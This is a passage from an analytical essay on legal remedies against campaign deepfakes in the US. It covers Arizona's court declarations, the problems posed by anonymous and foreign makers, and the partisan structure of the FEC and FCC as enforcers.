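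Arizona leaves enforcement to judges. A candidate can sue over a digital impersonation, and courts must rule on emergency requests within two business days. The main remedy is a court's declaration, not damages. Wilson and Woynerowski, lawyers at the firm Holtzman Vogel, argue that Arizona's approach satisfies the First Amendment where California's failed. They are advocates for the model and cite no ruling that has upheld it. But their main point is sound, because a declaration leaves the video online and adds a court's finding to the debate. Lee's campaign can also put that finding in its own ads, which avoids one weakness of warning labels.

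A declaration is most useful when the sponsor insists that a recording is real or refuses to say. It would have done little for James Talarico, because the NRSC had already labeled its video as AI-generated and openly defended it. A ruling that the reading never took place would not have resolved the dispute, which was over whether the fake was fair.

Fast rulings also risk mistakes. A candidate embarrassed by a genuine recording could ask the court to declare it fake, and two business days gives forensic experts little time to debate whether it is. If the judge wrongly agreed with the candidate, voters would have an official reason to dismiss a real recording. Judges should therefore be able to decline to rule, and the law should require the candidate to swear that the recorded event did not happen.

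### Anonymous and foreign makers

All of these remedies except an official correction work best against a known defendant. A station's license publicly identifies who is responsible for a broadcast, but an account that posts a deepfake may not show a real name. A victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the platform to hand over account records. Because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, courts usually want evidence of a valid claim first and may give the poster a chance to object. This process can easily take longer than ten days, and the records may lead only to a throwaway email address.

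The rule is even harder to enforce against foreign makers of campaign content. Federal law bans foreign spending on American elections, but the threat of prosecution does little to deter people who will not travel to the United States. The Justice Department charged 13 Russians over interference in the 2016 election, but not until February 2018, and it never brought any of them to trial.

Officials handled a correction much better in 2024. On October 24, a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Trump. The county's election board said the same day that the video was fake, and federal agencies attributed it to Russia the next day. The makers had staged the scene with real objects, so a law limited to AI would not have covered it.

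The county could do this again, because it knows what its own ballots and envelopes look like. The federal response is less certain, because in 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and cut back the intelligence office and the cybersecurity agency staff who worked on the problem.

### Partisan enforcers

Every complaint in this section set one party's officials or activists against the other party's candidate, or could be suspected of doing so. Jacobs chairs the New York party that opposed Blakeman. Doyle is a Democrat, as is Oregon's secretary of state, Tobias Read, whose office is investigating Lockwood. Paxton, who released a deepfake himself, was Texas's chief legal officer.

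The federal agencies handle this danger in opposite ways. The FEC cannot act without votes from both parties, so neither party can use it against the other, but it often does nothing. The president's party can hold a majority of the FCC's five seats, so the FCC can act, but it can also enforce rules selectively. In January 2025 its departing Democratic chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, dismissed complaints about ABC, CBS, NBC and a Fox station. Days later the FCC, under Brendan Carr, revived all of them except the one about the Fox station.

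In November 2026 the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders urged the incoming Congress to impeach Carr, accusing him of punishing news outlets that criticized Trump, according to a summary on Nieman Lab. The ruling that ABC was likely to prove retaliation came later that month. An agency with that record would have trouble persuading broadcasters that it was judging a deepfake on its merits.

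Voters are much less divided over the conduct itself. Greenwood reports that in a survey for the consultants' foundation, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to show an opponent saying something he never said. The disagreement is likely to be over who judges violations and whom they pursue.

Even a fair enforcer will look partisan if one party sponsors most of the ads. Republican advertisers sponsored 81% of the ads on Wesleyan's October list and Democrats 12%, so an agency that picked cases at random from the list would open almost seven against Republicans for each one against Democrats. It could defend that record only by publishing every complaint it received, including those it rejected, and its reasons for each decision.
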